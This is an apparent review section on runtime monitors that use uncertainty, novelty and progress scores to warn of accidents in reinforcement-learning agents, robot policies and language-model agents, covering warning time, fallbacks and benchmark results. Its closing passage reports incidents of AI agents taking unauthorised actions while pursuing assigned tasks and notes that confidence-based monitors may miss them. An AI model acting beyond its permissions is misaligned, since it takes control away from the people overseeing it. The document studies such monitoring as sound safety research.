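The tests on LunarLander and the other environments scored monitors by how well they detected a fault the researchers introduced, which is different from predicting harm. A robot arm may keep working safely after it becomes heavier, so an alarm about the weight can be correct even though no accident follows. In the platform game, a beetle can kill the agent even when nothing about the game has changed.

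Eilers, Burton and colleagues, in *Safety Assurance with Ensemble-based Uncertainty Estimation and overlapping alternative Predictions*, state what a detector must do to prevent harm. The novelty it detects has to go together with higher risk, and the detection has to be accurate and early enough for the system to reach a safe state before the risk becomes unacceptable. The requirement about timing compares two durations:

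time from alarm to accident ≥ time to start the fallback + time the fallback needs to work

The left side is the warning time. It can't be determined from the detection delay alone, because that delay is measured from the start of the fault. An alarm 50 steps after a fault begins is early if the accident would happen after 500 steps, but useless if it happens after 40.

### Falls into lava

Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019), in *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, directly tested whether uncertainty predicts harm. They simplified the platform game CoinRun until lava was the only hazard. The agent gained 5 points for reaching the coin and lost 5 for touching the lava or running out of time. They trained five PPO agents with different starting weights on each of four training sets, which had 10, 25, 50 and 200 levels. The agents had therefore encountered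 lava in training, but in only a few layouts.

Combining the five agents, by a vote on each action or by averaging their policies, did not significantly reduce the number of falls on unseen levels. Kenton and colleagues then left the actions alone and tried to predict the falls with the score

U = αμ + βσ

Here μ is the mean of the five value estimates, σ is their standard deviation, and α and β are weights. The mean can reveal danger by itself, since an agent about to lose points should have a low value estimate. The standard deviation can separate states that have the same mean. For example, the estimates 3.1, 2.9, 3.0, 3.2 and 2.8 have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.14, while 5, 1, 3, 4 and 2 have the same mean but a standard deviation of 1.41. With α = −1 and β = 1, the scores are −2.86 and −1.59, so the second state ranks as more dangerous.

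The researchers ran one episode on each of 1,000 unseen levels and checked whether the score predicted a fall within the next 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps. For agents trained on 10 levels, adding the spread to the mean improved prediction one step ahead. It helped less at ten steps. It also helped less for agents trained on more levels, perhaps because varied training leaves fewer unfamiliar layouts for the spread to detect. The confidence intervals come from resampling the same test episodes, so they do not measure how much the result would change with five newly trained agents.

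The spread helped most where a warning is least useful. Kenton and colleagues point out that a fall begins with a jump, and that the agent cannot avoid the lava once it is in the air. Suppose it jumps at step 100 and lands in lava at step 108. An alarm at step 107 predicts the fall correctly but cannot prevent it. To be useful, the alarm would have to come at step 100, while the agent is still choosing whether to jump. Measures of prediction such as AUROC count a correct alarm equally whether or not anyone can still act on it.

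The same paper tested agents on a 5 × 5 grid, where an agent reaches the lava one step after choosing the wrong move. Plain DQN agents still walked into lava on unseen grids, even after training on 1,000 other grids. Averaging the value estimates of nine agents significantly reduced these accidents. So did a "blocker", a separate network trained to recognise moves that lead straight into lava. If the blocker rejects a move, the agent tries its next-best one, and the episode ends if the blocker rejects every move.

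Kenton and colleagues suspect that accidents were harder to reduce in CoinRun because of the delay between the jump and the fall. With more than 100 training grids, agents that used the blocker reached the goal less often than plain agents, possibly because it blocked too many safe moves.

### Unfamiliar traffic on a highway

The truck in the highway study by Hoel and colleagues had more time to react. It travelled at up to 25 metres per second, observed vehicles within 200 metres, and made one decision per second. In training, the other vehicles all drove in the same direction, with set speeds of 15 to 35 metres per second. Hoel and colleagues measured the uncertainty of the chosen action as the spread of ten value estimates divided by their mean. This settled at around 0.01 after about four million training steps, so they set the limit for a trusted action at 0.02.

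They then placed a stopped vehicle 300 metres ahead in the truck's lane, with slower cars blocking the lane beside it. A plain DQN agent braked too late and hit the vehicle. While the vehicle was far away, the ensemble also gave its highest value estimate to keeping the current speed, which would have led to a collision. But its uncertainty exceeded the limit as soon as the stopped vehicle came within sensor range, and the fallback made the truck brake hard enough to stop in time.

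The fallback slows the truck by 4 metres per second every second, so stopping from 25 metres per second takes 25² / (2 × 4), or about 78 metres. With 200 metres of visibility, the truck has to start braking within the next 122 metres, which it covers in 4.9 seconds. If the fallback had slowed the truck by only 1 metre per second every second, stopping would have taken about 312 metres, more than the 200 metres of visibility, so even an early alarm would not have prevented the collision.

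In another test, the truck was stuck behind a slow vehicle while a car approached from behind in the next lane at 55 metres per second. The plain agent changed lanes and caused a collision. The ensemble also assigned the highest value to changing lanes, but its uncertainty was above 0.025 for that action and about 0.015 for staying in lane and braking gently. The truck therefore braked gently in its lane until the fast car had passed, and then overtook.

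The plain agent differs from the ensemble agent in both its networks and its fallback, so comparing the two does not isolate the effect of the uncertainty limit. The ensemble's own preferred actions are more informative. They were dangerous in both scenes, which means the limit prevented the collisions. The margin was small, though, and a limit of 0.03 might have allowed the lane change.

These are also two chosen scenes. The paper does not give a collision rate for unfamiliar traffic in general, or measure how often the truck would brake for something unfamiliar but harmless, such as a car stopped on the hard shoulder. Hoel and colleagues expect that a real vehicle would still need a separate safety layer, though the uncertainty limit might reduce how often that layer has to activate.

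### An alarm eight metres from the obstacle

*An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (Maguire, Ketz and colleagues, 2021) measured how often a reaction to novelty prevents a collision. Its monitor's score is the error a network makes when it compresses and rebuilds the camera image. To gain time, the monitor fits a curve to the last 15 errors, extends it seven steps ahead, and raises an alarm if at least the last three predicted errors are above a limit.

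After an alarm, another program controls the car for 30 steps. It tries steering, throttle and brake settings and favours those that slow the growth of the error, on the theory that a more familiar view is safer. For example, turning into the next lane can remove the obstacle from the camera's view.

The researchers tested this in a driving simulator, with nine scenes in which an object such as a parked car or a vending machine stood in the car's path. Without any reaction, the car always hit the object. At 20 kilometres per hour, the method avoided 71 percent of the collisions on average, compared with 24 percent for random control settings. Its success rate in individual scenes ranged from 45 to 80 percent.

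On average, the alarm came about 8 metres from the object, or 1.4 seconds before impact at that speed. Maguire and colleagues report that this was sometimes too late for a response that would have worked with an earlier alarm. The warning is probably short because the error becomes large only when the object fills much of the picture.

The paper does not compare the method with braking alone. A car that slows by 8 metres per second every second stops from 20 kilometres per hour in about 2 metres, so full braking might have avoided most of these collisions. From 50 kilometres per hour it would need about 12 metres, and the average alarm would come too late. The result therefore shows that a novelty score can trigger a useful reaction at low speed, but it does not show that reducing novelty is the best reaction.

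### Learning from labelled accidents

The scores discussed so far need no examples of accidents, although developers may use some to choose weights such as α and β. Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, took a different approach and trained a monitor to predict accidents from past ones. It works as follows:

1. Developers run the trained agent many times and label each episode as safe or unsafe, depending on whether an accident happened.
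2. They divide the agent's value estimate for each action by a fixed width and round up. With a width of 0.2, estimates of 3.05 and 3.15 both become 16, while 3.25 becomes 17. States in which every action has the same rounded value form one group.
3. They represent each episode by the groups that occurred in it.
4. A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, learns to estimate the probability that an episode is unsafe.
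5. At run time, the forest updates this probability at every step from the groups visited so far. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of a 95 percent confidence interval reaches 50 percent.

The interval widens as the trees' predictions diverge, so disagreement triggers the alarm sooner. But the trees predict whether an accident will happen, whereas the members of a value ensemble predict future reward.

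The researchers tested the monitor on 1,000 new episodes in each of three tasks. They defined an accident as the cart leaving the safe part of its track in CartPole, the car crossing the left border in MountainCar, and a collision in a highway simulator.

| Task | Labelled episodes (unsafe) | Accidents predicted | False alarms | Average warning | Shortest warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
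| CartPole | 2,200 (215) | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104.5 steps | 67 steps |
| MountainCar | 2,200 (279) | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74.2 steps | 57 steps |
| Highway | 4,000 (222) | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3.1 steps | 1 step |

The monitor did very well on the two simple tasks. On the highway, it missed about a third of the collisions, and more than half of its alarms were false. The highway alarms came with only about three steps left on average. Zolfagharian and colleagues emphasise that alarms come roughly halfway through an episode, and those three steps were 44.6 percent of the highway episode, because episodes that end in a collision are short.

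Stricter alarms give less warning. Requiring the lower end of the interval to reach 50 percent eliminated all 11 false alarms in CartPole, but it also cut the shortest warning from 67 steps to 8.

The method mainly needs examples of accidents. About 1 in 18 of the labelled highway episodes ended in a collision. If the rate were 1 in 10,000, collecting 222 collisions would take more than two million episodes, which is feasible in a fast simulator but not with real cars. The method also assumes that the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions and always picks the same one in the same state. Retraining the agent changes its value estimates, so developers would probably have to collect new labelled episodes after each update.

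SMARLA also has difficulty with unfamiliar states. If the agent reaches a group of states that never occurred in the labelled episodes, the monitor can either stop the agent or ignore the group. Zolfagharian and colleagues chose to ignore such groups because they were few and the predictions still worked. A value ensemble is meant to react in these states. SMARLA is therefore better suited to recurring kinds of accident, and uncertainty to situations for which no labelled accident exists. SMARLA was trained and tested on the same tasks, so the results give little evidence of how it would cope with a changed environment.

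The researchers let every episode run to its end after an alarm to see whether an accident followed. This is a sound way to measure prediction, but it doesn't show how many accidents a fallback would have prevented.

These tests of accident prediction date from 2019 to 2023 and used small agents in simple simulated scenes. They don't show how much warning the same scores would give with a more capable agent or a vehicle on a public road. Finding out would require operators' records of alarms and accidents, including alarms that weren't followed by an accident.

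### Fallbacks that cause accidents

Stopping is the simplest fallback, and it suits machines that are harmless at rest. A drone cannot stop its motors in mid-air, and a truck that stops in a motorway lane becomes an obstacle. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, note that a vehicle that brakes hard after a false alarm can be hit from behind, which happens frequently in road tests of some autonomous vehicles.

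A backup controller can keep the vehicle moving. Eilers and colleagues describe a rule similar to the truck's, in which a backup policy takes over when the variance of the value estimates exceeds a limit. The backup must work in the same conditions that caused the alarm. If it uses the same camera as the agent, a fault in the picture may cause errors in both. In the simulated car that Terrosi and colleagues studied, the safety monitor uses LiDAR, a laser sensor that measures distances, while the driving network relies on other sensors. Switching can also be dangerous in itself, because if the score hovers around the limit, the two controllers may alternate, with one steering left and the other right. Developers can reduce this risk by returning control to the agent only after the score has fallen well below the limit.

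Eilers and colleagues also try to avoid switching when several actions are equally good. They let the ensemble members vote on the action and compute the variance of the vote counts. With ten members and four actions, a unanimous vote gives a variance of 18.75, an even split between two actions gives 6.25, and votes of 3, 3, 2 and 2 give 0.25. Low variance normally indicates uncertainty, but the vote may also split evenly at a familiar fork with two good routes.

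The method therefore compares the ensemble's vote with its vote in the most similar familiar situation. If the ensemble splits 5 to 5 at the fork both with and without an unfamiliar object nearby, the difference is zero and the agent keeps control. Finding a matching familiar situation is easy in a grid world, where Eilers and colleagues tested the idea, but much harder on a road.

Asking a person for help takes longer than braking automatically. In the stopped-vehicle example, a person who needs 3 seconds to understand the situation can still stop the truck, because it has travelled only 75 of the 122 metres available. After 5 seconds it is too late. If an agent acts ten times a second and its alarm comes ten steps before the accident, a person has only one second to respond. The system therefore needs a safe action to take while it waits, such as slowing down. Kenton and colleagues suggest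 using their score to prompt human intervention, and they want few false alarms because each one may waste the person's time.

#### Caution in proportion to the risk

The system can also become more careful gradually instead of switching at a limit. Hoel and colleagues suggest a confidence measure, though they did not test it:

confidence = 1 − (c − c_min) / (c_safe − c_min)

Here c is the uncertainty of an action, c_min is a low reference level, and c_safe is the limit. If c_min is 0.01 and c_safe is 0.02, an uncertainty of 0.015 gives a confidence of 0.5, and 0.025 gives −0.5. Negative values count as unsafe. A safety system could, for example, lower the truck's maximum speed as confidence falls.

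Zhang, Cheung and colleagues (2020), in *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings*, tested a planner that weighs reward against predicted danger. An ensemble of dynamics models predicts where each plan would lead and how probable a catastrophe is at each step. The planner then maximises

predicted reward − λ × predicted risk

where λ sets the degree of caution. The risk is the share of models that consider a catastrophe likely, added up over the steps of the plan. Suppose there are five models and λ is 20. If a fast turn earns 10 points and two of the models predict a crash at one step, its score is 10 − 20 × 0.4 = 2. A slow turn that earns 6 points with no predicted crash scores 6, so the planner chooses it.

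The researchers trained the models on simulated cars of different widths and tested them on wider ones. Both planners used the same models, but the cautious planner drove more slowly and took a wider turn, while the ordinary planner clipped the corner. With the widest car, twice as wide as any in training, only the cautious planner completed the turn. In a task where a cart balances a pole, however, nearly all methods failed every attempt with the longest poles, and caution only delayed the failure.

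The risk in this formula is highest when every model predicts a crash, so it measures predicted danger as well as disagreement. The models need labelled catastrophes from training to make that prediction. They also kept learning during the tests, unlike a deployed agent whose networks are frozen.

Too much caution can also cause accidents, for example when a car drives far more slowly than the traffic around it. *Safe But Not Sorry*, by Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, tries to reduce over-caution by adjusting how cautious the agent is according to the uncertainty of a "safety critic", a network that estimates how unsafe the agent's behaviour is. The method is for exploration during training, so it is not evidence about a deployed monitor.

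#### When the agent improves

A fallback that works for one version of an agent may work less well for the next. Terrosi and colleagues call the share of the agent's crashes that a monitor prevents its coverage:

crashes with the monitor = crashes without it × (1 − coverage)

Suppose an agent would crash 10 times over a given distance, and the monitor prevents 9 of those crashes. After further training, the agent would crash only 5 times, but these are harder cases and the monitor prevents only 3. The vehicle now crashes twice instead of once, even though the agent alone would crash half as often as before.

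In driving simulations, Terrosi and colleagues found that improving the agent could make its monitor less effective. Their monitor detects obstacles instead of measuring uncertainty, but an uncertainty monitor could also become less effective if training removes the unfamiliar situations it detects well and leaves errors that the networks share. Developers therefore need to test the agent and monitor together after every update.

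### Reading a trace after an accident

Hodge and colleagues connect a system's operating record to its safety case, the documented argument that it is safe enough to use. The system should keep checking its safety requirements while it runs and log any violation that would invalidate the argument. Besides the monitor's score, an investigator needs the log to include the exact inputs, the chosen actions, each network's estimates, the threshold, the state of the fallback and the version of every network.

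The investigator can start by finding the last moment at which the accident was still avoidable, for example from the speed and braking distance, and then compare it with the trace:

| What the trace shows | Where to look first |
| --- | --- |
| An alarm while the accident was avoidable | A fallback that was missing, too weak or harmful |
| An alarm after that moment | A slow monitor, or a danger that became visible too late |
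| A rise that stayed below the threshold | The threshold and the smoothing |
| No rise | Errors shared by the networks, a familiar danger, or a cause absent from the input |

Zolfagharian and colleagues describe a highway collision in which the agent moves into the rightmost lane and speeds up during the first steps. A slower car then appears ahead. The predicted probability of an accident begins to rise at step 12 and passes 50 percent at step 14, but the agent keeps approaching until it hits the car. If braking at step 14 would have prevented the collision, the first repair is to add the missing fallback. If it was already too late, the investigator should examine the agent's speed and its distance from the car ahead before step 12, as well as the monitor.

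Replaying a crash can help show whether a monitor would have reacted in time to prevent it. Terrosi and colleagues record the starting conditions and every action of a simulated trip that ends in a crash. They then repeat the trip exactly, but allow the monitor to brake in the last 2 seconds. They chose this interval based on the car's top speed of 50 kilometres per hour, the reaction time and the braking distance. If the monitor could brake from the beginning, an early false alarm might slow the car so that it never met the hazard, and the replay would not test the monitor's response to it. However, this method leaves out accidents that false alarms cause.

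A real accident cannot be repeated exactly, but investigators can reconstruct it in a simulator. They can also run other monitors on the logged inputs to see whether one would have raised an alarm, for example because prediction error rose while the ensemble's spread stayed flat. Preventing the accident would also have depended on the fallback.

In hindsight, a small rise in the score can easily look like a warning that someone should have noticed, so the investigator should count how often the same rise occurred in episodes without an accident. If the score doubled ten seconds before the crash but also doubles 50 times on an ordinary day, it was of little use as a warning. A large spike just before impact can also be an effect of the accident, like the RND spike when the agent falls into the pit.

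## Robots and language-model agents

Most of the agents discussed so far are small networks trained from scratch on one task. Many robots and software assistants instead run on a single large pretrained network. A vision-language-action (VLA) model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A language-model agent writes text, and a surrounding program carries out some of it as tool calls, such as a web search or a command that deletes a file.

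An ensemble of models this large takes a lot of compute to train and run. It is also harder to say what counts as unfamiliar. A robot's developers can inspect the demonstrations they used to fine-tune it, but the network first learned from huge collections of images and text that nobody can easily describe. Since one step of a language-model agent may be a paragraph or a database update, a monitor can't simply take the variance of a few numbers.

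### Uncertainty from one robot policy

*Post-hoc Epistemic Uncertainty for Vision-Language-Action Policies* replaces the ensemble with a distance. It compares the network's internal features for the current observation with those for the fine-tuning demonstrations. The score is the variance of a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data. With only one stored observation, the score would be

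u = 1 − k² / (1 + λ), where k = exp(−d² / 2ℓ²)

Here d is the distance to the stored observation, ℓ sets how quickly similarity fades, and λ is a small constant. If λ is 0.001, the score is 0.001 at the stored observation, 0.63 at distance ℓ and almost 1 at distance 3ℓ. The full formula handles up to about 10,000 stored observations at once.

On simulated household tasks, this score ranked tasks by how often the robot failed about as well as a two-policy ensemble did, and it was up to 50 times faster to compute. But that comparison mainly tests whether a score can distinguish tasks with many relevant demonstrations from tasks with few. It is weak evidence that the score can rank moments within one task, which a runtime monitor has to do. Tests with altered inputs are more relevant. In these, separate scores for the camera, the instruction and the robot's own position indicated which input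 was unfamiliar, which would help a developer find the cause of a spike. All of these scores fail if a new scene's features are nearly the same as a familiar scene's.

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, make four altered copies of the network by adding small random changes to some of its weights, instead of training new networks. Each copy keeps its changes for a whole episode. The original and the copies each predict the next ten movements, and the uncertainty score is the variance among the five predictions, smoothed over the last five readings. The robot carries out only the original network's movements.

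Lee and Har compared this with sampling several times from the unaltered policy, which starts from random noise and so can produce different movements for the same picture. The spread of those samples mostly reflects the range of movements the policy has learned as acceptable, such as passing a cup on the left or on the right, so it is closer to aleatoric uncertainty. The table gives AUROCs for three groups of simulated tasks in which the researchers moved the objects, with 500 attempts in each group.

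| Tasks | Robot succeeded | Altered weights | Sampled actions | RND |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial relations | 43.8% | 0.961 | 0.943 | 0.815 |
| Different objects | 21.0% | 0.640 | 0.484 | 0.604 |
| Different goals | 32.8% | 0.891 | 0.848 | 0.859 |

Altering the weights worked best in all three groups, but it beat sampling by less than 0.02 in the first, and no method did much better than guessing in the second. The method also gives only a rough estimate of epistemic uncertainty, because the altered copies are not fitted to the training data as the members of a real ensemble are. The spread among the copies measures how sensitive the predicted movements are to the weights, which may or may not be greatest where data are scarce.

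### Progress probes

A robot can also fail in a familiar scene, for example by stalling halfway through a task it has practised. *Progress Probes P²* (Bhardwaj, Duan and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for such failures that estimates how much of the task remains, not how uncertain the robot is. It uses a linear probe on the internal activations of π0.5, an open-source VLA model. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight and adds up the results.

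To train it, the researchers ran 300 successful episodes through the network, 50 for each of six simulated tasks. They labelled step t of an episode of length T with the share of time remaining, 1 − t/T, so nobody had to label anything by hand. At run time the score is

score = estimated share remaining − (1 − t / average length of a successful episode)

The score compares the estimated fraction of the task remaining with the fraction expected at that step, so it is closer to a measure of surprise than of uncertainty. Suppose successful episodes last 200 steps on average, and a robot stalls at step 120 with an estimated 0.4 of the task remaining. The score is 0 because 0.4 is the expected fraction at step 120. If the estimate stays at 0.4, the score rises to 0.2 by step 160 and 0.4 by step 200, and an alarm goes off when it crosses the threshold.

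Bhardwaj and colleagues tested the probe against several kinds of monitor on 600 new episodes, half of them failures. Two of the monitors came from *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025), which combines an RND score for the observation with the entropy of sampled actions. Bhardwaj and colleagues used these two scores as separate monitors. The table gives AUROCs for telling failed episodes from successful ones and failed steps from normal ones. The last column repeats the episode test on tasks left out of the monitor's training.

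| Monitor | What it uses | Episodes | Steps | Episodes, new tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress probe | Estimated progress | 0.909 | 0.788 | 0.900 |
| SAFE-MLP | Activations, with labelled failures | 0.930 | 0.894 | 0.896 |
| SAFE-LSTM | The same, with a memory of earlier steps | 0.923 | 0.851 | 0.859 |
| FAIL-Detect | How unusual the activations are | 0.904 | 0.888 | 0.634 |
| RND | Novelty of the observation | 0.874 | 0.850 | 0.661 |
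| Action entropy | Spread of sampled actions | 0.793 | 0.790 | 0.843 |
| STAC | Consistency of successive actions | 0.477 | 0.442 | 0.482 |
| Robometer, fine-tuned | Progress estimated by a separate model | 0.922 | 0.830 | not tested |

The probe did nearly as well on whole episodes as monitors that had learned from 300 labelled failures, but on single steps it was worse than most of the other monitors, including RND. It was by far the fastest, taking 0.026 milliseconds per step compared with 550 for Robometer. The novelty scores, RND and FAIL-Detect, did much worse on new tasks, probably because everything about a new task is novel, including the robot's successful episodes.

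Episode length may explain part of the probe's success on whole episodes. An episode counts as a failure if the robot does not finish within a time limit, so failed episodes probably last longer. In the example above, the expected share remaining at step 300 is −0.5, so the score at that step is at least 0.5 even if the probe estimates that nothing remains to be done. Because each episode's score is the maximum over its steps, long episodes tend to score high regardless of the activations.

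The alarms also came late. With the threshold set to flag 5 percent of successful episodes, the probe had detected none of the failures a quarter of the way through the episode, 19 percent by halfway and 64 percent by the end. In the failures it caught, the first alarm came 60 percent of the way through the episode on average, compared with 53 percent for SAFE-LSTM and 75 percent for SAFE-MLP. These figures are measured from the start of the episode, so they do not show whether an alarm came before or after the robot's mistake.

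On a real robot arm, the probe's AUROC for single steps ranged from 0.92 for moving an open bag of candy to 0.26 for pouring coffee beans, where a spill takes up a tiny part of the picture. When Bhardwaj and colleagues left coffee pouring out of the probe's training, its score on that task rose to 0.84. They report an average of 0.78 for the probe, the highest of all the monitors, but the mean of the six task results is 0.72 for the probe and 0.76 for FAIL-Detect. The published average may pool the steps from all tasks. Each task had 20 episodes, so the individual results are unstable.

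### Signals from a language model

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A monitor for a language-model agent can use those probabilities or one of several other signals.

| Signal | How the monitor obtains it | Main difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Token probabilities | Reads them as the model writes | Many commercial models do not release them, and they depend on wording |
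| Disagreement among sampled actions | Runs the same step several times | Multiplies the cost of every step |
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a number | Usually too high, with no theory behind it |
| Probes of internal activations | Trains a small classifier on them | Needs access to the network and usually labelled examples |

None of these isolates epistemic uncertainty. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. The usual formula measures epistemic uncertainty by the disagreement among plausible networks. A deployed language model is one network, so its measured epistemic uncertainty is zero and the formula counts all the uncertainty as aleatoric, even when the model lacks a fact. The model's token probabilities could be the same for a coin flip as for the meaning of "kichwa", a word it doesn't know, and repeated sampling could give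 the same even split of answers.

The closest substitute for an ensemble is to train several small sets of extra weights, called adapters, on one frozen model and measure how much the resulting versions disagree. This takes less compute than a full ensemble, but all the versions share the frozen model's mistakes. Another approach is to train small probes on a model's activations. Lin and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which such probes separated questions that nobody could answer from questions that a larger model could answer, so the activations contain some information about the difference that the output probabilities do not reveal.

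If a user's request is ambiguous, the agent should ask what they meant, and if the agent lacks a fact, it should look it up. A single score that mixes these two kinds of uncertainty cannot show which response is right.

### Many good wordings and many good actions

Token entropy can spike even when all the likely answers mean the same thing. A model asked for the capital of France might answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". If each has probability 1/3, the entropy over wordings is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, but the entropy over meanings is zero. Semantic entropy corrects for this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing and computing the entropy over the groups.

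Grouping is harder for actions. Two commands that differ in one letter may delete different files, while two very different searches may lead to the same page. Lin and colleagues point out that whether two actions are equivalent depends on their consequences for the task, not on what the words mean. As with a game-playing agent, entropy can also be high because several next steps are equally good. For example, an agent could find a customer's order by asking for the order number or searching for the email address.

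### Uncertainty over a whole task

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, a paper from the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), set out a formal account of how uncertainty builds up over an episode. At each turn the agent takes an action, the stored state changes, and the agent receives an observation, such as a user's reply or the result of a database query. The stored state contains the conversation so far and the database, which the agent can see only through its tools. If U is entropy, the total for T turns is

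U(episode) = U(task and request) + Σ [U(actionᵢ | what came before) + U(observationᵢ | actionᵢ, state)]

Most earlier methods keep only the action terms and add them, average them or take the largest. Oh and colleagues name four obstacles to doing better. First, every available estimator has a serious drawback for agents, as listed in the table of signals above. Second, the observations come from people and programs whose behaviour the agent's own probabilities do not describe. Third, interaction can reduce uncertainty as well as pass it on. Fourth, researchers have little data to check a score turn by turn, since only 4 of the 44 agent benchmarks in the paper's survey label individual turns.

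Their evidence comes from τ²-bench, in which an agent handles customer-service requests from a simulated user. They averaged each signal over the episode and tested how well it separated failures from successes. They chose GPT-4.1 because most recent commercial models do not provide token probabilities consistently.

| Model and tasks | Success rate | Token log probability | Token entropy | Stated confidence |
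| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1, retail | 50.9% | 0.597 | 0.580 | 0.575 |
| GPT-4.1, telecom | 51.7% | 0.624 | 0.611 | 0.685 |
| Kimi K2.5, retail | 44.7% | 0.469 | 0.468 | 0.523 |
| Kimi K2.5, telecom | 96.5% | 0.645 | 0.664 | 0.580 |

Most of these AUROCs are close to what random guessing would give. The last row is also unreliable, because each set has 114 tasks, attempted once, and a success rate of 96.5 percent leaves only four failures. When the researchers plotted the scores over an episode, the curves for failures and successes overlapped. In the telecom tasks, uncertainty even fell more sharply towards the end of failed episodes than of successful ones.

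They also measured the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to the simulated user's messages. These differed markedly from the probabilities assigned by the model that wrote the messages, so an agent's surprise at a customer's reply is a poor measure of how unpredictable the customer is.

Accurate confidence scores for each step are also not enough to calculate the chance that the whole task will succeed. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with a coin. Suppose a task has two steps, and both succeed if the same coin flip lands heads. A confidence of 1/2 is correct for each step, and multiplying the two gives 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead one step needs heads and the other tails, the product is still 1/4, but the task never succeeds.

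### Questions that lower uncertainty

A customer asks an agent to book a flight to London, and eight flights are equally likely to be the one they want, so the agent starts with log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. The agent asks which day, and the customer names one of four equally likely days, each with two flights, which leaves 1 bit. But the formula above adds 2 bits to the total because the reply was unpredictable. A monitor that sums uncertainty over the episode would therefore rate the agent as less certain after the question than before it, and would give a better score to an agent that picked a flight without asking.

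*Towards Reducible Uncertainty Modeling for Reliable Large Language Model Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026), an earlier draft of the ACL paper, made this its main argument. Under its proposal, a question or lookup that is consistent with the facts so far lowers the total uncertainty by the amount of information the answer provides about the user's request. All other actions add their uncertainty to the total, as before. In the example, the question would lower the total by 2 bits.

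The proposal reflects a real drop in uncertainty about what the customer wants, but it would be clearer to track that uncertainty separately. The proposal's total is no longer the entropy of the episode, which can never fall as the episode gets longer. The method also requires a reliable way to classify actions and an estimate of the information in each answer, which is known to be hard to obtain. The published version moved the proposal to an appendix and includes no test of whether it predicts failure better than a plain average.

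### Predicting failure step by step

*Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how early in an attempt an agent's uncertainty predicts failure. The researchers gave five openly available models difficult research questions that require many web searches, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt and eight attempts per question. At every step the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers computed four scores from its token probabilities. They then tested how well each score predicted a wrong final answer from only the steps so far.

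Halfway through an attempt, no score had an average AUROC above 0.60, and 90 percent of the way through, all were below 0.70. The average AUROC of stated confidence rose to 0.85 at the last step. Classifiers that combined the five scores did no better than stated confidence alone at any point. An alarm for stated confidence below 90 at the halfway point would have caught 96 percent of the failures, but it would have flagged about 93 percent of all attempts.

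Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to changes of plan. In one example, an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70 to 55 over four searches as it tried different combinations of clues, then rose to 95 once it found the right man. The low values came from searches it was about to abandon. On one set of questions, 87 percent of attempts contained at least one such change, with an average of 8.5 per attempt. The correlation between confidence and correctness stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the last change and rose to between 0.3 and 0.5 in the five steps after it. The agent also has more evidence in these later steps, so this comparison alone does not prove that changes of plan cause the weak early signal.

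A test on command-line tasks supports the explanation. Agents changed plans less often in these tasks, where their actions alter files and so commit them to a course. Confidence stated at the halfway point had AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 for the three models tested. This is more encouraging for safety, because it is most important to stop actions that have lasting effects.

Early warnings also have to lead to a useful response. Li and colleagues compared agents that paused to reconsider when confidence dropped with agents that finished, checked their final confidence and started again if it was low. For a similar number of steps, starting again gave more correct answers. Restarting works for web searches, which have no lasting effects, but it cannot recover a deleted database. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) applied each of four kinds of intervention at every step of each recorded attempt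 and measured the change in the final score. Signals that were better at detecting failure did not lead to greater improvement, and the steps with the highest uncertainty were mostly not the steps where intervening helped most.

Some failures may even lower token entropy. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that neither the probability of the agent's text nor its stated confidence was enough to identify failures in long tasks. The steps that looked most anomalous in failed attempts were highly repetitive, with an average repetition score of 0.981. An agent stuck in a loop keeps writing nearly the same text, and a language model can easily predict text that has already appeared. A simple count of repeated actions might detect these loops better than an uncertainty score.

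### Unauthorised actions

In several incidents in 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions while pursuing an assigned task. It is unclear whether any published report on these incidents includes a measurement of the agents' uncertainty.

Such a measurement might not have shown a spike. An agent may carry out a forbidden step fluently and with good reason to expect that it will help complete the task, much as the CoinRun agent ran competently past the coin. Li and colleagues asked for confidence that the answer would be correct, and an agent could be right about that without having permission for what it did. A program that checks each tool call against a list of permitted actions tests for permission directly, however confident the model is.
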